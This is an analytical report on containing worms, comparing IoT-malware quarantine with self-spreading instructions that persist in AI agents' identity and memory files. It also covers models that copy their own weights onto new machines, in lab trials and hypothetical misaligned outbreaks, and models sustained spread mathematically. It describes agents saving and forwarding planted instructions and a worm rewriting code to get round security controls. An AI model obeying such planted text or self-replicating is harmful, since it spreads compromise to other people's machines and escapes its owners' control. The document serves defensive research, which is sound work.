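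| BADBOX 3.0 | About 200,000 in one relay network | Disruption announced in November 2026 | Too early to know |

None of these operations repaired the devices. Another operator who finds a way in can still take over a box that has lost its controller. HUMAN advises owners to stop using any box that behaves strangely.

### What quarantine adds and what it costs

Quarantine is one of the few measures that work on a device nobody can repair. As soon as it begins, quarantine stops the device from infecting or attacking others, and it pushes the owner to find a lasting solution, even if that means throwing the device away. It could also reach most infected devices, since Çetin and colleagues found that 88% of Mirai's addresses belonged to consumer broadband providers. Noroozian found in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that many of the exploited devices were the providers' own routers, which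 providers may be able to update without involving customers.

The provider in the trial missed most infections: its daily list of infected customers contained only about a tenth of the addresses that the researchers' own sensors detected on a given day. A daily list also delays quarantine. If infections ended at a constant rate and lasted 12 hours on average, quarantining every device at the 24-hour mark would remove only 14% of the time they spend spreading Mirai. The real benefit should be larger, because the few infections that last for weeks account for much of that time, and quarantine shortens those the most.

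Quarantine also takes the whole household offline, even if only one camera is infected. Of the 137 quarantined customers, 16% told the provider that they could not work, 10% complained about the disruption and 4% threatened to leave. Almost half phoned the help desk. Some had been running small businesses on a home connection. But 22% of all the customers interviewed said they were satisfied with how the provider had handled the problem, compared with 12% who were unhappy or angry.

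A provider can reduce these drawbacks by blocking only harmful traffic. That would still slow the spread if the provider could identify the traffic, but the customer might never notice and would have little reason to fix the device. The operator of a misaligned AI agent faces the same choice. The operator could suspend all the agent's access until somebody corrected it, which would also stop its useful work, or block only its contact with other agents and risk leaving it uncorrected for months.

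The provider pays for the quarantine, but most of the benefit goes to others. Mirai searches the whole Internet at random, so if a provider's customers own 1% of the vulnerable devices, even a perfect quarantine cuts the worldwide spread by only 1%. Infected devices elsewhere can still reach those customers. Çetin and colleagues report that only a fraction of providers have a quarantine system, and they suggest that governments might have to make providers legally responsible for dealing with infected customers.

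## Infections that pass between AI agents

Restarting a camera deletes Mirai, because Mirai runs only in memory, but an infection in an AI agent can return after a restart. The software that runs an agent loads some of its saved notes and standing instructions into the language model at the start of every session, so a harmful instruction in one of those files is loaded again each time.

An instruction can spread between AI agents if it makes each agent pass it on. The agent repeats it in messages, and other agents save what they read and repeat it in turn. The copies are pieces of text, and the hosts are agent installations. The infection doesn't change the model's weights, so replacing the model doesn't remove it. Most of the research treats this as an attack, but *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the Swiss university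 EPFL, points out that such instructions could also emerge without anyone designing them.

### Which files carry the infection

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) analysed the source code of three open-source programs for running agents. They found 31 places where an agent could store text that the program would later load back into the model. On each program, a single message started a chain that infected three agents with no further human involvement. Infected agents sent the text on when they ran scheduled tasks, so a neighbour's next scheduled task could reinfect a just-cleaned agent.

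An infection spreads far more easily from some of these places than from others. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation, so an infection could survive only in their files. Of the agents that became infected, 88% had saved the text in their identity file, which describes the agent's character and goals and loads at every session. These agents infected 55% of the agents they met next. Agents that had saved the text in another file infected only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up.

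At those rates, an agent with an infected identity file infects one other agent, on average, if it meets about two before somebody cleans it. An agent infected through another file has to meet about six. Deleting an agent's notes is also a poor way to clean it. In a longer test, the researchers wiped every file except the identity file after each meeting, and all four texts tested were still spreading after 20 generations.

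### The AgentWorm trials

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of trials, reported in *AgentWorm*. They built a worm for OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run agents on their own machines and connect them to messaging apps. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. They tested the worm on a private network with an unmodified version of the program.

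The team tested five language models, three routes of infection and three harmful actions, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in all. A trial counted as a success only if the target agent saved the instructions, carried out the harmful action after a restart and passed the instructions on in a new conversation. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. Add-ons from OpenClaw's marketplace were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

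These rates are partly the result of repeated attempts. An infected agent could try each target up to three times, and the average success rate on the first try was only 46%.

None of the infected agents recovered by itself. Zhang and colleagues restarted 90 of them five times each, and the instructions were still in the files of all 90. The infection weakened when agents had to retype it. Chains that spread by direct message reached an average of three agents out of a possible five, because each model reworded the text and made it vaguer. Chains that spread through add-ons, which every agent downloads in the same form, reached an average of 4.8.

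The weakness extends beyond OpenClaw. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of trials on a separate program, Hermes Agent, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model and a similar route. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them and loads their full text only when an agent needs it, which probably explains much of the difference.

All five models were already in use by March 2026, and newer ones may resist infection better. But a model's capability doesn't reliably predict its resistance. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the texts they tried, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

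### How fast owners would have to clean

Zhang and colleagues put their success rates into an SIS model of 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. If owners clean 5% of the infected agents each cycle, the infection settles at 95–97% of all agents, depending on the language model, and if they clean 50%, it settles at 37–58%.

The team concluded that frequent cleaning can't prevent a large outbreak by itself. Their formula gives a more exact answer. Let k be the number of contacts per cycle, s the chance of infecting each one and c the share of infections that owners clear. By the end of a cycle, one infected agent has become 1 + ks infected agents, of which a share 1 − c remain after cleaning. The infection shrinks if (1 + ks)(1 − c) is below 1, which means that

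c > ks/(1 + ks).

With five contacts and the average success rate of 63%, ks is 3.15, and owners must clear more than 76% of infections in every cycle. With one contact, they must clear 39%.

| Chance of infecting a contact | One contact per cycle | Two contacts | Five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (most resistant model) | 29% | 44% | 67% |
| 63% (average) | 39% | 56% | 76% |
| 84% (least resistant model) | 46% | 63% | 81% |

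Limiting how many other agents each agent can talk to would help a great deal, much as throttling does against network worms. But it would also limit the useful work that agents do together.

A single mass clean-up achieves little in this model. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once an infection is widespread, defenders have to reset most of the infected agents at once or it will spread through the network again. At AgentWorm's average rates, even resetting 99% of them wouldn't be enough. If owners then went back to clearing 5% per cycle, the infection would return to half its old level in a little over three cycles.

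That time depends on the length of a cycle, which the model doesn't specify. In one recorded trial, a newly infected agent sent the instructions to its next target within two minutes of receiving them. If a cycle lasts minutes, people can't clear three-quarters of infections in time, so the cleaning would have to be automatic.

The model probably overstates the danger, though. It assumes that every agent is equally likely to contact every other, so nothing limits how far the infection can travel. It gives cleaned agents no immunity, which leaves out owners who also change a setting when they clean. It also assumes that an agent that has refused the instructions is just as likely to follow them next time, although it might refuse again. The success rates come from a laboratory in which the infected agent had up to eight turns of conversation per attempt, no other messages competed for the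 target's attention and nobody was watching. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success in real use.

Owners would have to clear a large share of infections even if the real success rate were far below the laboratory average. At a tenth of that average, with five contacts per agent, they would still have to clear 24% of infections per cycle.

### What has happened on a real network

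Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million of its posts, up to 18 March 2026, for text that asked agents to pass it on. Excluding one large spam campaign, they found about 2,000 such posts by about 400 accounts.

They could not confirm that any of these had spread from agent to agent for long. In nearly every case a handful of accounts wrote most of the posts, and when those accounts stopped, the others soon stopped too. The one partial exception was a mock religion, whose followers kept posting for a little while after its main account slowed down. Curious humans may have been responsible for some of those later posts.

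The search relied on keywords, so it could have missed subtler cases. But the researchers also built a private imitation of Moltbook and failed to find a text that spread beyond the first agent it infected. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and infected agents diluted the text when they reposted it. The researchers overcame these obstacles only by adding a conventional program that altered the agent's files directly. So the effective reproduction number for text alone on an open social network was probably below 1 in early 2026. Agents that work together inside a company trust each other more, and there is no comparable search of their messages.

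### Carriers among agents

OpenClaw has built-in settings that could stop the worm, and Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds on four of the five models. The first restricts the commands an agent can run on its machine. The second, sandboxing, makes the agent work in a temporary container, so any changes it makes to files disappear when the session ends.

| Setting | Instructions saved | Harmful action carried out | Instructions passed on |
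|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Commands restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| File changes isolated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped all the harm, and it cut the worm's measured success to zero because the study counted a trial as successful only if it included the harmful action. But agents still saved the instructions and passed them on almost as often as before, so the restriction's efficacy against spread was only about 0.08. These agents are carriers, like the machines that kept spreading Conficker after defenders had cut it off from its creators. The harm returns if an owner later relaxes the restriction, or if the instructions change to something that needs no command.

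Some agents became carriers with no change to their settings. Kimi K2.5 often saved the instructions but refused to carry out the harmful part after a restart. It did the harm in 48% of trials and passed the instructions on in 55%. An owner who looks only for harmful actions would miss these carriers.

Carriers can also appear as a text changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to spread political and ideological messages along chains of agents, and in several chains the message faded while the agents remained just as likely to pass something on. In the 20-generation test, some altered versions spread better than the originals. A filter that looks for the original wording would gradually stop working against such an infection.

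Isolating file changes broke the cycle at its first step, so a cleaned agent with this setting can't be reinfected in a way that survives a restart. The setting presumably doesn't repair a file that the worm altered earlier, so an owner should turn it on first and then restore the file, much as the owner of a camera should change the password before restarting it. The setting also prevents the agent from making useful lasting changes to its own files.

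Isolation may also leave a smaller gap, because an isolated agent might still spread an infection for the rest of one session. When Zha and Wang turned off file writing on one of their three programs, agents stopped saving the infection but could still pass it on, presumably by repeating a message they had just read. Zhang and colleagues would have missed this kind of spread because they checked only in a fresh conversation, where an agent that had saved nothing would have had nothing to repeat.

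### How many agents have the protection

If isolation does block infection completely, and a share v of all agents have it turned on, each infected agent infects 3.15 × (1 − v) others per cycle. By the same formula, v has to exceed 98% if owners clear 5% of infections per cycle, while 68% is enough if they clear half.

Actual coverage appears to be close to zero. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw settings file they could find on the code-sharing site GitHub. None of the 14 files from active deployments restricted commands or isolated file changes, and neither did any of the 36 backups of settings that people had used. Yet 29 of the backups required a login to connect to the agent, so many of the owners had thought about security. A login doesn't stop this worm, because it arrives in messages that the agent is already allowed to read.

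Fourteen files is a small sample, and even if it were random, the true share could be as high as 23%. People who publish their settings may also differ from those who don't. But the reasons for the low coverage seem likely to apply widely. Both protections are off unless the owner turns them on, and one owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before giving up on it. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning isolation on by default, as Microsoft did with its firewall after Blaster.

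### Written warnings

An easier fix is to add a warning to the agent's instructions, but the two studies that tested this found different levels of protection. Zhang and colleagues collected warnings that OpenClaw users had recommended to each other. General advice to be careful cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. The strongest warning was that agents should never change their own settings in response to a request in a message, web page or add-on. It cut the rate to 37%, an efficacy of about 0.43. If every agent had this warning and five contacts per cycle, owners would still have to clear 65% of infections each cycle to stop the worm from spreading.

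Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a warning gave agents near-total immunity. It described self-spreading ideas and told agents to refuse any request that also asked them to pass it on. The researchers then ran an automated search for texts that would get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. After more than 150 attempts, no text had spread beyond the first agent.

The two groups used different models, infections and warnings, so each result could be right for its own case. The results may differ because the texts in the second study had to contain an open request to be repeated, which is exactly what the warning described. AgentWorm's instructions looked like routine setup steps, and some arrived in add-ons that the agent had already installed. Zhang and colleagues observed that when the warning and the worm's instructions were in the same file, models gave them equal weight and followed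 whichever was more specific.

Deleting an infection does not by itself protect an agent from reinfection. Adding a warning gives some protection, but the warning usually sits in one of the files that these infections alter. An infection that gets through once could delete the warning and leave the agent as vulnerable as before.

### Cures that spread

In many cases in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, warned agents not only refused but also persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its identity file. In one example, the new file included an instruction to be suspicious of its own instructions in future. This resembles a counter-worm that cures agents through conversation, though the study gives no rate for it.

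Other researchers had already designed a cure that would spread this way, in response to *Agent Smith* (2024). In that paper, Gu and colleagues showed that one altered image could spread through a population of a million agents. The agents talked in random pairs about images from their own collections, and an agent that had received the altered image tended to keep choosing it and sending it on.

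In each round, half the agents asked questions and half answered, and an infected agent could infect its partner only when it was asking. This halves the rate of spread in the SIS model. The infection therefore dies out if γ, the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, is more than half of β, the chance that it infects its partner when asking. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. An agent recovers when the image drops out of its collection, but the next partner that sends it the image can infect it again.

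In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to change both rates by adding a few protected agents to the population. When a protected agent detects the harmful image, it produces a harmless one that agents prefer. Ordinary agents then choose the harmless image and pass it on, so the cure also reaches agents whose owners have installed no protection.

The team protected four agents in a population of 128, or about 3%. When no agents were protected, nearly every agent was infected at the peak and at least 94% were still infected after 50 rounds. Protecting four lowered the peak to between 55% and 78%, and no more than about 3% of agents were infected after 50 rounds. The cure came too late to prevent most agents from being infected, as often happens with counter-worms, and between 84% and 92% had been infected at some point in the first 32 rounds. Protecting 16 agents lowered the peak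 to around 40%.

The immunity is temporary. In most of the tests each agent kept only ten images, and it could be infected again once the cure dropped out of its collection. An attacker can also use the cure to design a new harmful image. Wu and colleagues tested this by releasing such an image after the first outbreak had ended, and it caused a second wave with a lower peak than the first.

The team argues that defenders have the advantage in such a contest, because agents only have to prefer the cure, while the attacker's image has to be preferred and also cause harm. This may be true in the long run, but each new version of the attack can do damage until a protected agent meets it and produces a new cure. As a side effect of the cure, protected agents kept choosing the same one or two cure images, which could make the whole population's conversations monotonous.

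### Controlling what an agent reads back

Zha and Wang propose a defence, RTW-A, that doesn't depend on the model recognising an infection. They observe that in every infection cycle, an agent saves untrusted text, later reads it back, and then does something risky, such as messaging another agent. RTW-A adds rules to the software around the model to interrupt this sequence at different points.

Only the owner can change the agent's identity and security files, and only while the agent is not running. The software labels any other file that contains outside text, and does not load a labelled file into the model while the model can take risky actions. New memories stay in a separate store until they fit a fixed format that excludes free-form instructions. After reading something from outside, such as an email, the agent can still summarise or analyse it but needs approval to send messages,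 run commands or change important files.

Zha and Wang prove that an infection cannot complete its cycle under these rules, provided that the software checks every relevant read and action, the labels survive restarts and the model can't remove them. A cleaned agent could read the harmful text again but could not act on it in a way that spreads it. The rules blocked all the attacks from the study, but Zha and Wang tested them on only one of their three programs and have not yet published how much the rules slow an agent down.

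The approvals may be the weak point. Much of what people want an agent to do is read messages and reply to them, and these rules require approval for every reply to an outsider. An owner who tires of this and approves everything loses that part of the defence.

The proof also assumes that the agent's files are clean when the labelling begins. If an owner installed the defence on an infected agent and marked its existing files as trusted, the agent would keep loading the infection at every restart. The rules would then let only the owner change the infected identity file.

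## AI systems that copy their own weights to new machines

Infections that agents pass on as text need a working model on every host. That model often runs on a company's servers, where the company can replace it or switch it off. A worm that carries a model's weights, or downloads them on each new machine, doesn't have this weakness. But each copy takes more work, because the worm has to get into another machine, put a file of several gigabytes there, make the model run on whatever hardware it finds, and start an agent that looks for the next machine.

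### Early tests

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in China reported that two open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had copied themselves. According to a blogger's notes on the paper, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, the success rates were 50% for Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and 90% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B. The models copied their weights and supporting software to another file system, which is much easier than getting into someone else's computer, and changed strategy when they met errors. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an essay on the tests, the result matters but fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

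RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), splits the problem into 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running there. The team tested five leading models and judged that none was yet a credible threat. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

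AISI cautioned that a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that passes them all might still fail at the whole process. For example, a model that succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time.

### Copying a model after breaking in

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested the whole process, from hacking to self-replication, in the paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%, and the older Qwen 3.5-122B succeeded in 6% to 19%.

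Each target ran a web application with a planted flaw and had a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models. The researchers told the models to replicate, and the software around them automatically approved every command.

Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. If that model then has to continue copying without help, later generations spread at its success rate rather than Claude's 81%.

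The reproduction number depends on both the success rate and how many vulnerable machines a copy finds before somebody removes it. To replace itself, a copy has to try more than three vulnerable machines at a 33% success rate, or about 17 at 6%.

### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one high-end GPU. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. On average, the worm identified the flaw in 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network.

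The worm took over 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. News coverage often quotes 73.8%, which Guan and colleagues describe as a share of the network, but that figure matches the 23.1 machines as a share of the 31.3 whose flaw the worm had identified.

Single attempts usually failed. Of 954 attempts, 82% identified the flaw, 36% gained full control and 32% produced a new copy. Most failures came from badly written code rather than a bad plan. Repeated attempts made up for this, because other copies of the worm later tried the machines where earlier attempts had failed, often with a different approach.

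The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, whereas Code Red infected hundreds of thousands of machines in 14 hours. Each target took hundreds of queries to the AI model. The SIS model fits this worm poorly because the number of infected machines rose by about three a day from the start, instead of doubling at regular intervals, and growth slowed further once only the hard-to-infect machines remained.

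Guan and colleagues made the network easy to infect. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran security software. In the main experiments the model ran on a pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied, so the worm didn't have to install it. In a separate test of that step, the worm set up the model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. On the other hand, the researchers gave the worm no way to hide or resist removal, which a real attacker would probably have added.

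Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines, and copies on the other 28 sent their queries to a GPU elsewhere. Guan and colleagues argue that disabling any subset of infected machines leaves the worm working, because the remaining copies share the load and can retake cleaned machines. That is true only while the remaining copies can reach a GPU. If defenders cut off every GPU the worm was using, including any outside the company, copies on ordinary machines could no longer plan. The GPU machines are the hubs of this network, so a company should know where its own are.

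Two of the team's observations suggest how a fix could be undone. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on a machine, so Guan and colleagues put all their containment outside the machines it could control. A copy could likewise get around a repair installed on a machine it still controls. Copies also shared any passwords they found, so wiping one machine leaves its passwords with the other copies. Defenders also have to change those passwords, as website owners had to replace their keys after Heartbleed.

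### Patching one flaw out of several

Code Red used one flaw, so one patch protected a machine from it completely. The Toronto worm looked for any weakness in each machine, such as an old bug, a weak password or an insecure setting. Patching one flaw protects a machine completely from such a worm only if the machine has no other flaw the worm can use.

This can be written as an efficacy. Suppose a host has n usable flaws, and a copy tries each of them once with a chance p of success. It gets in with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Patching one flaw reduces n by one, so

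efficacy = 1 − [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]/[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

The table sets p at 44%, the Toronto worm's success rate in attempts where it had identified the flaw.

| Usable flaws per host | Chance of getting in before the patch | Chance after patching one flaw | Efficacy of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 69% | 44% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 82% | 69% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 94% | 90% | 0.05 |

With two flaws per host, patching one of them on every host stops the worm only if R0 is below about 1.6. With three flaws per host, R0 has to be below 1.2. These figures are optimistic, because a copy that can keep retrying a flaw will eventually get in through any that remains.

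Newly published flaws give the worm more ways into a machine. Guan and colleagues set up three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. When given published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A fully patched host can therefore become vulnerable when someone publishes a new flaw, and it stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch for it.

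Measures that work regardless of which flaw the worm exploits avoid this problem. Dividing a network into sections limits how many machines each copy can reach, and requiring a login for every request makes it harder for a copy to spread from a captured machine. Guan and colleagues expect even basic division to reduce the worm's reach substantially. If each copy could reach a tenth as many vulnerable machines, the worm's reproduction number would fall by about nine-tenths, whichever flaws those machines had.

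### Running a model on cheap devices

GPUs are the worm's weak point only if it can't run without them. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two Anthropic researchers, published experiments on this question in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They concluded that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices.

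They first showed that such devices can run a capable model. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion parameters, among them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

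That is about 34,000 tokens a day. If one target took 300 queries with 300-token answers, writing the answers alone would take nearly three days. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days.

In a second experiment, researchers planted a worm on one of eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that GLM-5.2 reached seven in the fifth trial and that the model it installed on the devices was Llama 3.1-8B. GLM-5.2 was therefore spreading a much smaller model rather than copying itself.

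The two results together don't yet demonstrate a worm that can run on TV boxes. Researchers set up the model on the real boxes themselves, and the model that did the work on the emulated boxes was far too large to run on such hardware. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. One with nine billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. At their past rate of improvement, small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

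Saxton's own test shows how far the smallest models are from this. He ran a one-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls his lights. It wrote 13 tokens a second, far faster than the linked TV boxes. But when he asked it to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices, it tried to do so anyway. The computer could not run a version four times the size alongside its normal work.

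### Copies that leave notes

Zhou and Freeman also let small models leave notes for the copies that came after them. According to 华尔街见闻, the first generation set up a model on unfamiliar hardware 45% of the time, and later generations did so 61% to 84% of the time without retraining. Letting the small model consult the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because the small model couldn't work out what to ask.

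This means R0 could rise during an outbreak. If spread is proportional to success at this step, an increase from 45% to 84% would raise an R0 of 1.5 to 2.8 and the critical coverage from 33% to 64%. The copies that survive a partial fix would also keep their notes, so a remaining 1% could spread faster than the original population did at the same size.

### What could hold the spread down

Computing power is probably the tightest limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports the researchers' estimate that a worm on as many devices as the Kimwolf botnet, more than two million, would have about the computing power of 40 Nvidia H100 chips. That is tiny by an AI company's standards. If each copy of the model ran on a group of 15 devices, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies.

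The 15 boxes in the experiment shared one local network, but most homes have only one or two. A copy spread over 15 homes would have to pass data between them for every token, so it would probably run slower than 0.39 tokens a second.

Dividing a copy among many devices also makes it fragile. If no device has a spare and defenders clean 5% of them at random, 54% of the copies lose at least one part and stop working. Partial coverage would then achieve far more than it does against an ordinary worm. But if the incomplete groups can find one another and recombine, the loss falls to about 5%. The experiment didn't test this recombination.

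The size of the weights limits copying speed less than it might seem. Saxton's compressed model took up 768 megabytes per billion parameters, so a 26-billion-parameter model compressed the same way would take up about 20 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second could send that in a little over two hours, which is a small part of the time a copy needs.

However, the transfer is easy to notice. Stanciuc reports that Internet providers could look for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine the customers involved. Heavy uploads from a TV box would not prove that it held an AI model, because some infected boxes already relay other people's traffic, but the box would still be worth quarantining.

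The slow spread gives quarantine more time to work than it had against Mirai. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days, defenders have to remove about a fifth of them each day to stop the growth. If providers removed only a tenth each day, the doubling time would lengthen to about five and a half days. A single sweep that removed 99% of infections would set the worm back by 20 days, compared with about eight hours for Mirai in its first day. If defenders kept searching, that could be long enough to find many of the remaining infections.

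A worm can download its weights again from a public site instead of sending them from device to device, as Zhou and Freeman point out. The site's owner could then cut every route that runs through the site, as the owner of a package registry can. But blocking a popular model would inconvenience many ordinary users who download the same files, and any copy of the worm that still had the weights could pass them on directly.

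Defenders have the most control when the malware depends on a hosted model. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet that prompts Grok, xAI's model, to choose from a list of actions that keep the malware installed. If xAI refused these requests, every infected machine would lose that help at once. The malware would still be on those machines, as copies of TrickBot were after its servers went down.

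### The sceptics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusions. Nolan reports that his three main points were that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to demonstrate the headline claim.

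The researchers largely concede the point about logins, and according to Saxton, they describe the results as an upper bound for that reason. But unprotected devices are common in the real world, or Kimwolf could not have grown so large. Palisade's models and the Toronto worm also had to break into their targets, although those targets were weak too.

Kurtzer's point about instructions matters more for misalignment than for criminal misuse. All these experiments show what models can do when somebody asks them to spread, and none shows a model deciding to spread on its own. Criminals can give the same instruction. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet built around an AI agent that already spreads between servers, though people direct it through the messaging app Telegram. This is evidence that criminals will use agents in this way, but not that agents can operate without human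 direction.

Sceptics are right that nobody has shown a small model sustaining itself on real household devices, but there is less support for concluding that this is far off. In 2025 the leading models struggled to install copies of themselves on new computers. By October 2026 a model with nine billion parameters could set up a copy on most of the hardware it tried.

### What nobody has measured

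No experiment has measured R0 for an AI worm on a real network, but the Toronto results allow a rough illustration. Since the number of copies rose almost steadily from one to about 21, around 11 were running on average. They made 20.4 new copies in seven days, or about 0.26 per copy per day. R0 is that rate multiplied by the number of days a copy lasts.

| Average life of a copy | R0 | Critical coverage with a perfect fix |
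|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.8 | 45% |
| 14 days | 3.6 | 73% |
| 30 days | 7.8 | 87% |
| 90 days | 23 | 96% |

If defenders removed each copy within about four days on average, the worm would die out without any patching. If they took a month, they would have to protect 87% of vulnerable hosts to stop it. A patch for one of two flaws has an efficacy of 0.36, so it could stop the worm only if defenders also removed copies within about six days on average.

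The rate of 0.26 could be too low, because the network began to run out of uninfected machines, or too high, because real networks have far fewer vulnerable machines for each copy to find and some have defenses. Nobody knows how long a copy would last. A household might restart its TV box every night or leave it on for a year, and a model that takes up most of the box's memory might slow it so much that the owner throws it away.

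Efficacy is just as uncertain, because it depends on how many usable flaws a typical host has. The Toronto team planted the flaws in their network, so that number can't be estimated from it. It is also unclear what share of vulnerable machines could run a capable model. That share determines how many hosts can sustain the worm without help, and it will grow as models become more efficient and household devices get better chips.

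Some measures would help whatever these numbers turn out to be. 华尔街见闻 notes that the United Kingdom has banned weak default passwords on new smart devices, though the devices already in people's homes will take years to be replaced.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can't replace the copies that people have already downloaded, and deleting the model from public sites doesn't remove them. Built-in refusals don't help much because, as Guan and colleagues point out, anyone who controls the machine can bypass them. The Toronto worm ran on a model that anyone could download in 2025, and most of the downloaded copies probably still exist.

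The weights therefore remain a permanent source of new outbreaks. Even if defenders removed every running copy, a person or another AI agent with access to a stored file could start the worm again. In this respect, the people who hold the weights resemble the operators who rebuilt Emotet, except that there may be millions of them and most mean no harm.

With such a source, it matters how far below 1 the effective reproduction number is. If each copy makes R new ones on average and R is below 1, a single restart eventually produces

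1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

copies before it dies out. That is two copies if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. A fix that only just exceeds the critical coverage would stop each outbreak in the end, but every new one could still infect a hundred machines first. Defenders would also have to keep up that coverage for as long as anyone kept the weights and there were machines able to run them.

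## Remediation strategies compared on one example outbreak

Suppose 100,000 AI agents run on their owners' machines and copies of a misaligned agent can take over any of them. Each copy makes 0.4 new copies a day while all the other agents are susceptible. Even without an organised defence, owners remove each copy at a rate of 0.1 a day by reinstalling their agents or shutting them down. R0 is therefore 4, and the infection settles at 75,000 agents.

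These numbers are only illustrative, and a real outbreak could be much worse. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AgentWorm would have an R0 of 21 to 32 if owners cleared 5% of infections per cycle. But testing every strategy on the same outbreak makes them easier to compare, and real cases suggest which results to trust.

### Deleting copies

A sweep that deletes 99% of the copies leaves 750. They double every 2.3 days at first and reach 37,500, half the old level, in about 15 days. The rush to clean PCs before Michelangelo's trigger date in 1992 also reduced incident reports only temporarily, though the dip lasted a few months.

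To end the outbreak by repeated deletion, defenders have to remove at least 26% of the remaining copies every day, on top of the natural losses. At 20% a day, about 19,000 agents stay infected. At 33% a day, the population takes 98 days to fall to about one copy, and at 45% it takes 35 days. The first day is the hardest, because removing 33% then means cleaning nearly 25,000 of 75,000 agents.

The collapse of file viruses after the move to Windows 3.1 supports this result, because owners had to keep removing the viruses to use their PCs. Organised removal has rarely come close to the required rate. The FBI's PlugX operation, for example, probably reached no more than about 28% of infected US computers in five months.

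### Protecting agents

A perfect immunising fix ends the outbreak only if it reaches more than 75% of the 100,000 agents, infected or not. At 60% coverage, each copy could still make 1.6 new ones, and about 15,000 agents stay infected. Code Red is consistent with this. When it restarted in August 2001, owners had patched about a third of the machines it had infected, which slowed the worm but didn't stop it.

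With a patch half-life of 45 days, the median for common Windows programs in Nappa and colleagues' data, coverage reaches 75% after 90 days. If the owners of 30% of agents never patch, coverage stops at 70% and about 5,000 agents stay infected indefinitely. Conficker, for example, still infects industrial machines 18 years after Microsoft released the patch.

A new default avoids much of this delay. Suppose the developer sends out an update that restores clean files and turns on a setting that blocks reinfection. If the update eventually reaches 90% of agents, and half of those still due to get it receive it every five days, coverage passes 75% in 13 days. Once coverage reached 90%, it would fall back below 75% if more than one in six owners of updated agents switched the setting off.

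Far more Windows Update users were fully patched once automatic updates were on by default, which supports the case for that default. The CrowdStrike failure is the counterexample, because a faulty update spreads as fast as a good one.

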